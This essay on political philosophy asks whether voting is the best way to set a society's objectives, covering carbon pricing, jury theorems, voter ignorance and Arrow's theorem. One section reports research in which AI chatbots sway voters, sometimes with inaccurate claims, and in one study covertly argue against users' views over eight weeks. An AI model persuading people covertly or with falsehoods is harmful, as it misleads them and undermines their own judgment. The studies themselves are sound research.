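# Whether voting is the least bad way to choose a society's objectives, and what could replace it

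## The two problems of government and the claim that democracy solves both least badly

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Democracy* defines its subject as a way of making binding decisions for a group in which the members take part as equals at some essential stage. This covers both direct democracy, in which citizens decide on laws themselves, and representative democracy, in which they choose representatives to decide for them. The members may be equal only in having one vote each. The definition leaves open whether democracy is a good way to decide anything, which philosophers have argued about since Plato.

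Every government has two problems to solve. The value problem is deciding what the society should aim at and how much each aim counts against the others, such as how much growth to give up for cleaner air or how heavily to tax the rich to help the poor. The information problem is finding out which policies would achieve those aims. In Spencer Greenberg's interview *Systems of governance built on prediction markets* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson treats this division as basic to every decision, from firing a chief executive to passing a law.

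Many people think democracy does both jobs badly, but less badly than anything else. That could easily be true of only one job.

### A carbon tax as an example

A carbon tax charges people and firms for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. To choose the rate, a government needs some idea of the harm a ton does. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) estimates that harm in dollars by adding up effects on farming, health, flooding and much else over all future years. Most of the harm is far in the future, so analysts discount it, which means reducing its value by some percentage for every year of delay. At a constant discount rate r, damage of D dollars that arrives in t years counts today as D / (1 + r)^t. A hundred dollars of damage a century from now counts as about $23 at a rate of 1.5%, about $8 at 2.5%, and about 12 cents at 7%.

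EPA's discount rates change over time, but the starting rate still greatly affects the estimated cost. Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists the agency's figures for a ton emitted in 2020: $120 with a starting rate of 2.5%, $190 with 2%, and $340 with 1.5%. No measurement of the climate can show which figure is right, because they differ in how much the future should count, which is a question of value.

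How far the tax would cut emissions is a question of fact that experts have not settled. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, pooled 483 estimates from 80 studies and found immediate and substantial cuts in at least 17 of 21 carbon pricing schemes. Piseddu, Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Carbon Pricing*, re-examined the same evidence, keeping only estimates with a low risk of bias and enough statistical power to detect an effect of the size expected for that scheme. That left 91 estimates and nine effective schemes, eight in China and one in the United States. Most carbon prices have been so low (the median was $12 a ton) that their effect is hard to distinguish from everything else that affects emissions. Piseddu and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, the evidence does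 not show that carbon pricing fails.

The two problems overlap somewhat, as the discount rate shows. EPA bases its rates on a formula from the mathematician Frank Ramsey, r = ρ + ηg. Here ρ is how much less a benefit counts merely because it comes later, g is how fast consumption per person will grow, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer. Estimating g is forecasting, choosing ρ is an ethical decision, and setting η involves both. EPA then sets the parameters so that the starting rate matches interest rates observed in markets. Those rates reflect how people trade present money for future money, but whether a government should weigh unborn people's losses the same way is a value judgment.

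Voters have to answer all of this with one mark on a ballot paper. Canada's federal carbon price began at $20 a tonne in 2019 and had reached $80 by April 2024, with a rise to $95 due on April 1, 2025, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *A eulogy for carbon pricing and what comes next*. The opposition Conservatives had built their platform on ending carbon pricing, but on the day of the planned rise the Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, scrapped the consumer tax himself. He described it as something that "doesn't work", the trade site Canadian Accountant reported. If a voter backs a party because it opposes the tax, her ballot doesn't show whether she cares little about the climate of 2100, cares a lot but believes the tax does nothing for it, or cares and believes the tax works but thinks it costs her household too much.

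Surveys suggest that support for climate policies depends in large part on what people believe the policies will do. In *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, Douenne and Fabre (2022) surveyed a representative sample in France after the Yellow Vests protests and found that the French would largely reject a carbon tax whose revenue was paid back equally to every adult. Respondents overestimated what they would lose, wrongly thought the policy would hit the poor hardest, and doubted that it would help the environment. In *Fighting Climate Change*, a survey of 40,000 people in 20 countries, Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2025) found that videos explaining how climate policies work raised support for them, while videos that only showed the effects of climate change did not. However, people who dislike a tax may also be readier to believe that it fails, and the information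 that Douenne and Fabre gave respondents changed their beliefs only slightly. Even so, the French result was probably not a vote against future generations.

### What people can vote on

In this literature, a preference is a ranking of options, such as preferring the tax to no tax. Preference intensity is how much the person cares about which option is chosen. Majority rule is the simplest way to turn many preferences into one decision. It picks whichever of two options more than half the voters rank higher, regardless of intensity, so 51 people who would mildly like cheaper petrol outvote 49 who expect to lose their homes to the sea.

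A societal objective is a statement of aims, with their relative weights, that is definite enough to guide or judge policy. "Protect the climate" is too vague, but "treat each ton of carbon dioxide as $190 of harm" is definite enough, at least for that one aim. An outcome measure is a number, computed after the fact, that measures how well the society has met its objective. A company's share price already serves as one. For a country, Hanson suggests starting with gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, and adding leisure, nature and perhaps international respect. A government agency would publish the score every month. Many countries compute GDP without having agreed to maximise it, so having a measure doesn't show that a country has an objective.

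People can vote on representatives, policies or aims. When they elect a representative, they choose aims, policies and a person's character together. When they vote on a policy, as in a referendum on a carbon tax, they choose fewer things at once, but they may still vote "no" because of either their values or their beliefs about the tax's effects. In a vote on aims alone, they would decide something like how heavily to weigh harm in 2100 against income today. Greenberg asked Hanson whether citizens could state such weights in a survey used directly in the national score, without politicians, and Hanson thought they might.

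### Churchill's remark

The best-known statement of the common opinion comes from Winston Churchill, who was leading the Opposition when he made it in the House of Commons on November 11, 1947. He said that "Many forms of Government have been tried", that more would be, and that nobody pretended democracy was perfect. "Indeed, it has been said that democracy is the worst form of Government," he went on, "except all those other forms that have been tried from time to time". This wording comes from Hansard's *Parliament Bill*, the official record of the debate, and differs a little from the version that usually circulates. Churchill's words "it has been said" acknowledge an earlier source, and Langworth, in *Churchill's "Democracy is the Worst Form of Government…"*, credits him with publicising the line and traces it to some unknown predecessor.

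Churchill's famous sentence comes from a speech opposing a plan by Clement Attlee's Labour government to let the House of Lords, then a largely hereditary chamber, delay bills for only one year instead of two. He complained of planners who would do what they thought good for the masses "without any check or correction", and he compared a second chamber to the brake on a car. He also insisted that the people should rule continuously, with public opinion controlling ministers between elections as well as at them. The speech was therefore about restraining an elected majority, and its case for democracy rests on controlling and correcting those in power, without claiming that voters are especially wise.

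The remark means only that democracy has done better than the rivals people have tried. Democracy may still do badly if those rivals did worse, and an untried system might do better. Popular versions of the line often drop the words that limit the comparison to systems already tried. The economist Schansberg (2021) adds in *The Limits of Democracy* that democracy's strengths depend on the people governed, the people governing and the institutions around them. A comparison that holds for one country in one century may therefore fail for another.

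Historical comparisons are also between whole systems of government, each of which handled both problems at once. If elected governments have a better record than dictatorships, the reason might be how they choose aims, how they find out facts, or simply that voters can remove them.

When the statistician Andrew Gelman remarked over lunch that representative democracy seemed better than the alternatives, Hanson replied that Microsoft is in effect a dictatorship and does pretty well. In *Questions about Futarchy*, Gelman (2005) wondered whether Microsoft might do even better if employees and customers elected some of the people who run it. Microsoft's success is evidence that a hierarchy can be good at finding means. It is weaker evidence about the value problem, because a company starts with its main aim settled, and people who dislike that aim can usually work or shop elsewhere.

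The remark still has a point, because long use exposes faults in a system that don't show on paper. Hanson wants small trials of his ideas before any government adopts them, because he expects to find problems that nobody foresaw.

### Four positions

The orthodox view is that democracy is the least bad answer to both problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill thought democracy helps with the problem of values because giving everyone some power forces rulers to attend to everyone's interests. He thought it also helps with the problem of facts, because drawing many people into debate brings in more information and criticism.

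Hanson accepts at most half of this claim. In *Futarchy*, he grants that democracy seems better than autocracy but argues that democracies keep adopting "dumb policies" that hurt nearly everyone, even though people who understood the consequences objected beforehand. He proposes futarchy, in which elected representatives would define an outcome measure and betting markets would choose the policies expected to raise it. He would leave the choice of values to voting because he prefers to change one part of a system at a time, not because he thinks voting is the right way to choose them, as people often assume. He told Greenberg that he has other ideas for choosing values too. In a debate with the legal scholar Michael Abramowicz, he also acknowledged the danger that a legislature would define the measure badly.

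The philosopher Thomas Christiano makes the stronger claim that ordinary citizens are competent to choose a society's aims, though not the means of achieving them. He thinks they should set the aims and leave the means to legislators.

Jason Brennan, another philosopher, thinks voters do poorly at both. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Values-Only Voting* (2017), he compares Christiano's citizens to a yacht owner who names the destination and lets the captain sail. The owner can see whether he has arrived in Bermuda, but voters may not be able to tell how well a party has pursued their aims. If they elect a party whose only aim is full employment and unemployment doubles, the party may have failed, or it may have done the best anyone could in terrible conditions. Telling which takes the expertise that voters lack. Ilya Somin, on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, similarly argues that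 voters can hardly discipline officials who only pretend to share their aims unless they also judge the means, and then their ignorance matters again.

Brennan's direct arguments against voters' values vary more in quality. He observes that many university students cannot grasp basic political philosophy, but a person can fail an exam on theories of justice and still know what she cares about. His better point is that sensible aims depend on facts about trade-offs. Nobody can say how much growth to give up for the environment without some idea of how much the environment would benefit.

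Some who share Brennan's doubts favour epistocracy, in which political power depends partly on knowledge. Others favour a handover, which would give AI systems lasting authority over a society's decisions and possibly its aims. A person can think democracy solves both problems badly and still agree with Churchill. These critics differ from him in being confident that something untried would do better.

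Some liberals reject the question. Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* that no single scale can measure the welfare of millions of people, and that directing a whole economy towards one goal would require a complete ethical code ranking every need of every person, which nobody has. He thought that social ends are only individual ends that happen to coincide, and that the state should act where they do. He compared a nation that agrees to have a plan without agreeing on its purpose to a group that commits to a journey before choosing where to go. The economist James Buchanan put the objection more bluntly in a 1988 article, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), calling terms such as "national goals" and "social objectives" "confusing at best" because only individuals have values.

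Hayek argued against planning an entire economy, and his argument applies less well to a single shared problem such as climate change, because everyone lives under the same atmosphere. A government that declines to put a price on carbon has in practice chosen a price of zero, much as EPA concedes that any climate damage its models leave out implicitly gets a value of zero. Leaving most aims to individuals, as liberals propose, can shrink the value problem a good deal, but some of it must still be decided collectively.

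### Five tests

Anyone who proposes replacing voting as a way of choosing aims should answer the same questions as its defenders. The questions are whether a method matches what people want on reflection, treats them fairly, counts everyone affected, resists capture (a person or group bending it to their own ends), and allows correction.

"On reflection" means after learning the relevant facts and having time to think. The French people who rejected the tax partly because they misjudged their own losses may or may not have voted for what they would want on reflection. The test is also risky, because someone has to say what people would want if they knew more. Cafe Hayek warns that those who claim to discover a nation's higher interest are always particular individuals, usually with power or close to it.

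Some philosophers hold that fairness entitles people to an equal say, whatever results it brings. Others, including Richard Arneson, reply that power over other people must be justified in terms of those people's interests or rights, so only the quality of the decisions can justify any way of distributing that power. On their view, whether to keep equal voting depends on how well it works.

Estimates of the harm from carbon emissions depend heavily on whose losses are counted. The first Trump administration put the harm from a ton at between $1 (with a 7% discount rate) and $7 (with a 3% rate), according to Global ELR's *EPA Releases Updated, Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024). In 2021 the Biden administration put it at $51, also with a 3% rate. That is about seven times as high, mainly because the earlier estimate left out damage outside the United States.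 The people who suffer that damage cannot vote in American elections, and neither can people not yet born. The political theorist Daniel Bell, in the chapter *Is Democracy the Least Bad Political System*, calls this "the tyranny of the voting community" and lists it among four flaws of electoral democracy.

Capture threatens any procedure that has power worth capturing. Hanson gives the example of a politician who wants a particular road and writes it into the national outcome measure, so that the markets favour building it. He replies that lobbies already do the equivalent under present arrangements, but this is a fair defence only if his proposal would not make the problem worse.

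Churchill was concerned with correction, and some defenders of democracy base nearly their whole case on it. The essay *Wise Crowd and Democratic Spirit* concedes that crowds are often unwise and holds that the electorate's crucial function is to remove a government peacefully after it has had a chance to govern. The ability to correct mistakes matters for aims as well as policies, since a society can be wrong about what it wants. But the same power can be used to reverse good decisions. Canada dropped its consumer carbon tax six years after the federal price began, and whether that was a correction or a mistake depends on how well the tax was working and how much the future should count.

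## What a vote says about a voter's values

A vote can match what people want on reflection only if voters know what they want and mark their ballots accordingly. Mill thought people mostly do know what they want in their own affairs, and wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that the most ordinary person understands their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. The American philosopher John Dewey similarly wrote in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that the wearer of a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He concluded that experts who lose touch with ordinary people's needs end up serving their own interests.

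This is a good argument for asking people about troubles they already feel. It is weaker for troubles that a policy would cause, because people have to forecast those, and the French respondents who overestimated what a carbon tax would cost them were wrong about their own interests. It is weaker still for aims that bind everyone. A farmer knows better than any official how a drought harms her, but choosing a society's objectives means weighing her losses against those of a taxi driver, or of people living in 2100, and she has no inside knowledge of theirs. Mill and Dewey give a government reason to hear from everyone, but not to think that anyone is well placed to decide how much each person's losses should count.

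Mill wanted voters to put their private interests aside. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he wrote that a vote has no more to do with the voter's personal wishes than "the verdict of a juryman". Many voters seem to behave somewhat as he hoped. The political scientists Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet found in American surveys that people's votes depended more on how they thought the national economy was doing than on their own finances. But others vote for their own interests, and a ballot doesn't show which motive a voter had.

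The philosopher Jonathan Wolff has pointed out that when some people vote for their own interests and others vote for the common good, the result can be perverse. Suppose 100 people vote on closing a street to cars. Sixty live on the street and would gain, while forty drive along it and would lose. All forty drivers and twenty of the residents think the closure would be best for the town, but the other forty residents think it would be bad for the town. Sixty people would therefore benefit from the closure, and sixty think it is right, though not the same sixty. If the drivers vote for their own convenience and the forty doubtful residents vote for the good of the town, the closure loses by 80 votes to 20.

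### The jury theorem

If voters are like jurors, large numbers might make up for individual weakness. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, describe mathematical results of this kind as the technical core of the argument that democracy makes good decisions. The French mathematician Condorcet published the first one in 1785. He assumed that a group chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter picks the correct one with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. He also assumed that voters err independently, so that learning that one voter got it wrong tells you nothing about the next. For an odd number n of voters, the probability that the majority is right is then

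P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n.

Each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right, and the sum covers every k that makes a majority. If three voters are each right with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. As n grows, P(n) rises towards 1.

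The effect is large in big groups. If each voter is right with probability 0.51, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74% of the time and a majority of 10,001 about 98%. If that probability is 0.49, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, and it is right about 26% of the time with 1,001 voters and about 2% with 10,001.

Independence matters as much as competence. Suppose that on one question in five a misleading news story lowers every voter's chance of being right to 0.45, and that on the other four it is 0.525. The average is still 0.51, but a crowd of a million will be right on almost exactly four questions in five, and adding another million won't help. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a weaker theorem, under which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. In *Jury Theorems* (2016), they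 argued that competence and independence are in tension. Voters become well informed through news they share, so a misleading story can lead many of them to the same mistake.

The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Questions of fact do, such as whether a carbon tax of a given size would cut emissions by a tenth. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a correct answer to how much less, if at all, we should count harm to people because they will be born later. If there isn't, p has no meaning and the theorem doesn't apply. A 51% majority for some discount rate would then decide which rate to use, but it wouldn't be evidence that the rate is correct.

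If moral questions have correct answers, the theorem could apply to them, but nobody can check whether voters get them right more often than not, the way one can with forecasts of emissions. The theorem also assumes that voters judge independently, which is harder to believe about moral questions because people get many of their values from the same parents, schools and churches. Most voters in the American slave states of 1850 were wrong about slavery for shared reasons, so having more of them vote would have made the wrong answer more certain to win.

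The political scientist Nicholas Miller extended the theorem to voters whose interests conflict, and this modest version does bear on values. Each voter tries only to pick the option that serves her own interests, and the correct option is whichever serves more people. Suppose option A serves 55% of 10,001 voters, and each voter judges her own interests correctly with probability 0.6. Then A's expected share of the vote is 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 51%, and it wins about 98% of the time. This version requires little more than the self-knowledge that Dewey described. But like any simple majority vote, it doesn't account for how strongly each voter prefers an option.

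### Ignorant voters and mistaken voters

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that voters might sensibly stay ignorant because a single vote is so unlikely to decide an election. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an American's vote in the 2008 presidential election had, on average, about a one in 60 million chance of deciding it. If the better candidate's victory was worth $10,000 to a voter, her expected gain from voting for that candidate was about a sixtieth of a cent, too little to justify an evening of reading about health insurance.

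Rational ignorance mainly harms votes on policies. A person needs no research to know that she cares about her children's health or dislikes cruelty to animals. But ignorance can still distort how much weight she gives each value, because those weights depend on facts about trade-offs. Thinking through her values also takes effort, and having a single vote gives her no more reason to do that than to research policies.

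Defenders reply that voters can use shortcuts. The political scientist Arthur Lupia studied California's 1988 vote on five competing car insurance measures. He found that poorly informed voters who knew which measures the insurance industry backed voted much like well-informed ones. Defenders also argue that ignorant votes are random and cancel out, leaving the informed minority to decide.

The economist Bryan Caplan attacked this second defence in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). Errors cancel only if they point in different directions, and he argued that voters' errors about economics mostly point the same way. His main evidence was a 1996 survey in which 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists answered the same questions. The public was much more likely to blame economic trouble on foreign aid, immigration, high profits and new technology. A large gap remained after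 Caplan adjusted for income, job security and ideology. He thinks people hold such beliefs because they are comforting and because, with one vote so unlikely to decide an election, being wrong does them almost no harm.

If Caplan is right, a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right on some important questions, and large electorates get them wrong almost every time. But his evidence is about voters' beliefs about cause and effect, and he agrees that voters mostly want what is good for the country. His argument therefore weakens the case for voting on policies. Some critics take it as a reason to give knowledgeable people more votes.

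It has little bearing on votes about aims, and some of what the survey counts as error may even be a difference in values. A respondent who says that profits are too high may mean that they are unfair, and one who objects to foreign aid may care more about people at home. Economists can also share blind spots. I still think error explains most of the gap, because questions about cause and effect leave limited room for differences in values.

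### Voting as cheering

Geoffrey Brennan (an economist, not the Jason Brennan who criticised values-only voting) and the philosopher Loren Lomasky argued in *Democracy and Decision* (1993) that people may vote for aims they would never choose if the choice were really theirs. They compared voters to fans cheering at a match. A voter gets the satisfaction of expressing support whatever the result, but her vote affects the outcome only if it decides the election. If the chance of that is one in 60 million, a cent's worth of satisfaction outweighs any personal loss below $600,000.

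Someone who votes for generous foreign aid but never gives to charity may be posing, or she may be sincere and find it easier to follow her ideals when that takes little sacrifice. Defenders of voting give the second explanation, under which elections are a better guide to people's values than what they buy. It is hard to say whether, on reflection, she would endorse her vote or her decision not to give, and the answer could differ from person to person.

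Experiments on whether people vote this way have given mixed results. The economist Jean-Robert Tyran had students vote on whether everyone in the group should give money to charity. If Brennan and Lomasky were right, students should have voted for the donation more often when their votes were less likely to decide the outcome, but he found little sign of that. The students' votes depended more on whether they expected others to approve the donation. In a 2009 experiment by Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni, participants did vote for the more ethical option more often as their votes became less likely to decide the outcome.

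### Party loyalty and shark attacks

A voter might also get her aims from her party. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked American students about generous and harsh welfare plans. Liberals preferred the generous plans and conservatives the harsh ones when he didn't say which party backed them. When he did, liberals supported a harsh plan if Democrats backed it, and conservatives supported a generous one if Republicans backed it. Most students denied that the party had influenced them.

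This can damage votes on values as well as policies, because politicians who supply their supporters' aims learn nothing new from the votes. It also makes capture easier, since whoever controls the party partly controls what its voters want. Defenders reply that people choose a party partly for its values, and can reasonably treat its endorsement as evidence about what a plan would do. That reply works better for means than for aims. A Democrat may trust her party's judgment about whether a welfare plan reduces poverty, but it would be odd for her to rely on the party to tell her how much she cares about poverty.

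In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels made group loyalty central to their account of elections. They also argued that voters judge governments by whether times are good or bad, without working out whether the government is responsible. Their best-known example is from New Jersey, where sharks killed four people in the summer of 1916. Shore resorts were 75% vacant in high season, and some people blamed President Woodrow Wilson. Achen and Bartels estimated that he then lost about three percentage points of the vote in the four beach counties.

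Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, looked at all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. They estimated that an attack reduced the vote share of the president's party by half a percentage point in the county where it happened, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. They also ran the New Jersey comparison on nearly 600 state elections with no shark attacks. They found an effect as large as the one in New Jersey in 32% of them, and a statistically significant effect in 27%.

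Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that they never claimed that shark attacks matter in general. They expected an effect only in the rare cases where an attack cost many people money and someone blamed the president. They said the tests on other elections showed only that coastal and inland counties differ in many ways, and asked what else could have shifted the Jersey Shore vote in 1916. But if those differences so often produce a gap this large, four beach counties in one election are weak evidence that sharks caused this one. Achen and Bartels have broader evidence from droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century, for which voters usually punished the party in power. Even that may be rational, because a disaster can reveal how well officials prepare and respond, as Scott Ashworth and colleagues, whom Fowler and Hall cite, argue.

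If the effect was real, the hotel owners of New Jersey were mistaken about who could provide safe beaches and full rooms, but those were sensible things to want. Blind retrospection makes elections a worse way to judge governments, but it hardly affects a vote on aims.

### Persuasion by AI

Campaigns usually have little success in changing votes. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point. Since 2025, several large experiments have found much bigger effects from AI chatbots that argue with people by text.

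David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates in a national election. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the 2024 US experiment included more than 2,300 Americans. In that experiment, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai add that about a third of the effect remained after a month.

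Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how persuasive 19 AI models were in a study of 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Conversations averaged nine minutes, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained after a month. The researchers estimated that a chatbot using the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition. The chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but changes that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy.

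*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found, in experiments with 6,923 participants, that newer AI models were 4.6 points more persuasive than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points more persuasive than professional canvassers. Coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion. Somebody who changes her mind in such a conversation may therefore end up further from the view she would hold if she knew the facts.

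In all of these studies, the researchers arranged the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes by giving 3,160 Americans an assistant for ordinary tasks. For a randomly chosen group, over eight weeks, the assistant quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. It raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered it. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved by about one percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero. In another group, one openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved support by 21 points.

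A company that wanted to sway an election secretly would therefore have trouble getting enough of the right conversations. Users also rated the stealthy assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. However, the instruction was deliberately mild, and a company could train a model to persuade more forcefully. A campaign that got voters to talk openly to its chatbot shortly before an election could expect a larger effect.

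### Changed beliefs or changed values

In these experiments, people mostly reported their attitude to a candidate or a policy, which mixes beliefs with values. A model associated with the psychologist Martin Fishbein makes the mixture explicit. A person's attitude to a policy is

A = b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + …

where each b is how likely she thinks it is that the policy will have some consequence, and each v is how good or bad she thinks that consequence would be. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that a basic income will make many people stop working, which she rates at −10, and a 50% chance that it will end poverty, which she rates at +10. Her attitude is −6 + 5 = −1, so she is mildly opposed. A chatbot can bring her to +1 by persuading her that the chance of people stopping work is only 40%. It can also do so by persuading her that ending poverty deserves a rating of +14. A survey that asks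 only about basic income can't tell these apart.

Most of the evidence suggests the chatbots changed beliefs. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values made it less persuasive. *When Information Affects Attitudes*, a 2025 preprint, describes experiments in which an AI first asked people which belief their attitude rested on. Rebutting that belief changed the attitude more, and for longer, than rebutting another relevant belief. The 20-country climate survey also suggests that beliefs changed, since it was explaining the policies that raised support. But facts can also make someone care more about a consequence she had overlooked, and the large experiments did not measure values separately.

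What gets people to act seems to differ from what changes their attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In the second experiment, the chatbots raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Of eight strategies, supplying information about the issue was the best for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so the chatbots probably got people to act on values they already had. Voting is also an action, and an AI could change an election result by affecting who turns out, without changing anyone's mind.

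Two much smaller studies looked more directly at values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for a harsher view of acts they had rated leniently and a more lenient view of acts they had rated harshly. On a nine-point scale, the lenient ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and the harsh ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and both changes were still there two weeks later. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, which could explain these changes, but Teng and colleagues report checks that ruled this out. A changed rating also need not mean changed values, since someone who thinks of an excuse for the manager can judge him less harshly without caring any less about fairness.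 With so few participants, the study is a better reason to run a larger one than to conclude that chatbots can change people's moral values.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 Americans to advise someone facing a real dilemma. Some participants first discussed it with a chatbot instructed not to recommend anything, and the rest read a fixed text written by AI. Those who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal aims such as achievement, relative to concern for others and for tradition. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a standard questionnaire about what people consider important in life, and it had almost disappeared by the next task, which participants did without AI.

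If chatbots mostly change beliefs, voters' aims are safer from chatbots' influence than their views on policies are, provided that some institution can separate the two. A false claim about what clean air costs can still change how much of it people ask for. And if a government surveyed citizens about national priorities just after they had discussed them with a chatbot, it might record weights for those priorities that the citizens would no longer give an hour later.

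## Combining many people's aims into one objective

Even if all voters knew what they wanted and said so honestly, a government would still need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective choice or ranking. Choosing a rule is fairly easy when there are only two options. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one extra supporter break a tie.

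With three options, majority rule can break down. Suppose a country is deciding which aim should take priority when growth (G), health (H) and nature (N) conflict. Its voters form three equal groups:

- The growth group ranks G > H > N.
- The health group ranks H > N > G.
- The nature group ranks N > G > H.

Growth beats health by two to one, because the growth and nature groups both prefer it. Health beats nature and nature beats growth by the same margin. Whichever aim the government puts first, two-thirds of voters would prefer the same alternative. The majority's ranking is therefore inconsistent, even though every voter's own ranking is consistent. Condorcet described this pattern, called a majority cycle, in 1785, in the same work as his jury theorem.

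A cycle gives power to whoever decides the order of the votes. If parliament first compares growth with health and then puts the winner against nature, nature wins. If it starts with health against nature, growth wins, and if it starts with nature against growth, health wins. The aim introduced last always wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can choose the national priority without voting.

### Arrow's theorem

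The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better. Earlier writers had examined rules one at a time, but Arrow, who began the work as a graduate student, listed some conditions that a good rule should meet and asked which rules met them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
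- It always produces a collective ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts that option higher.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose every strict preference becomes the collective one whatever anyone else wants.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

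Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Majority rule fails only the ban on cycles, which is why people often describe the theorem as a generalisation of Condorcet's discovery (*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, 2025).

A simple case shows why the conditions clash. Suppose a rule treats the three groups alike and the three aims alike. In the cycle above, every comparison splits two to one. Under independence, the rule can use only that split, so it must settle all three comparisons the same way. Letting the larger side win each time produces the cycle, and letting the smaller side win produces the same cycle in reverse. To avoid both, the rule must treat every two-to-one split as a tie.

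Now suppose the groups' rankings are G > H > N, G > N > H and H > G > N. Growth leads health by two to one, and health leads nature by two to one. Both results count as ties, so a consistent ranking must put growth level with nature. But all three groups prefer growth to nature, so the rule must also put growth higher, which is a contradiction. Arrow proved that treating voters or aims unequally doesn't avoid this contradiction either, unless one voter becomes a dictator.

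Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meets all its conditions for every possible set of rankings, but it doesn't establish how often a given rule fails on the rankings people actually have. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when he concluded in 1982 that the "will of the people" is an incoherent idea. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) replaces such conditions with numerical measures that researchers can calculate for a particular election and that distinguish small breaches from large ones.

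The conditions are also open to dispute, and independence is the one that most people give up. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) concludes from the literature that a rule based on rankings must weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes, and that many usable rules do so. A good reason to weaken it is that a voter who ranks five other options between growth and nature probably cares more about the difference than someone who ranks them next to each other, and independence forbids a rule to use that information.

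Another way around Arrow's result is to let people grade the options instead of ranking them. Each voter might call each aim excellent, good, acceptable or terrible, and the rule would rank aims by their median grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that with an odd number of voters this meets all of Arrow's conditions, once they are reworded for grades. It works because grades carry more information than rankings. A voter who grades two aims "good" and "terrible" would rank them the same way as one who grades them "good" and "acceptable". But the method depends on people meaning roughly the same thing by each grade.

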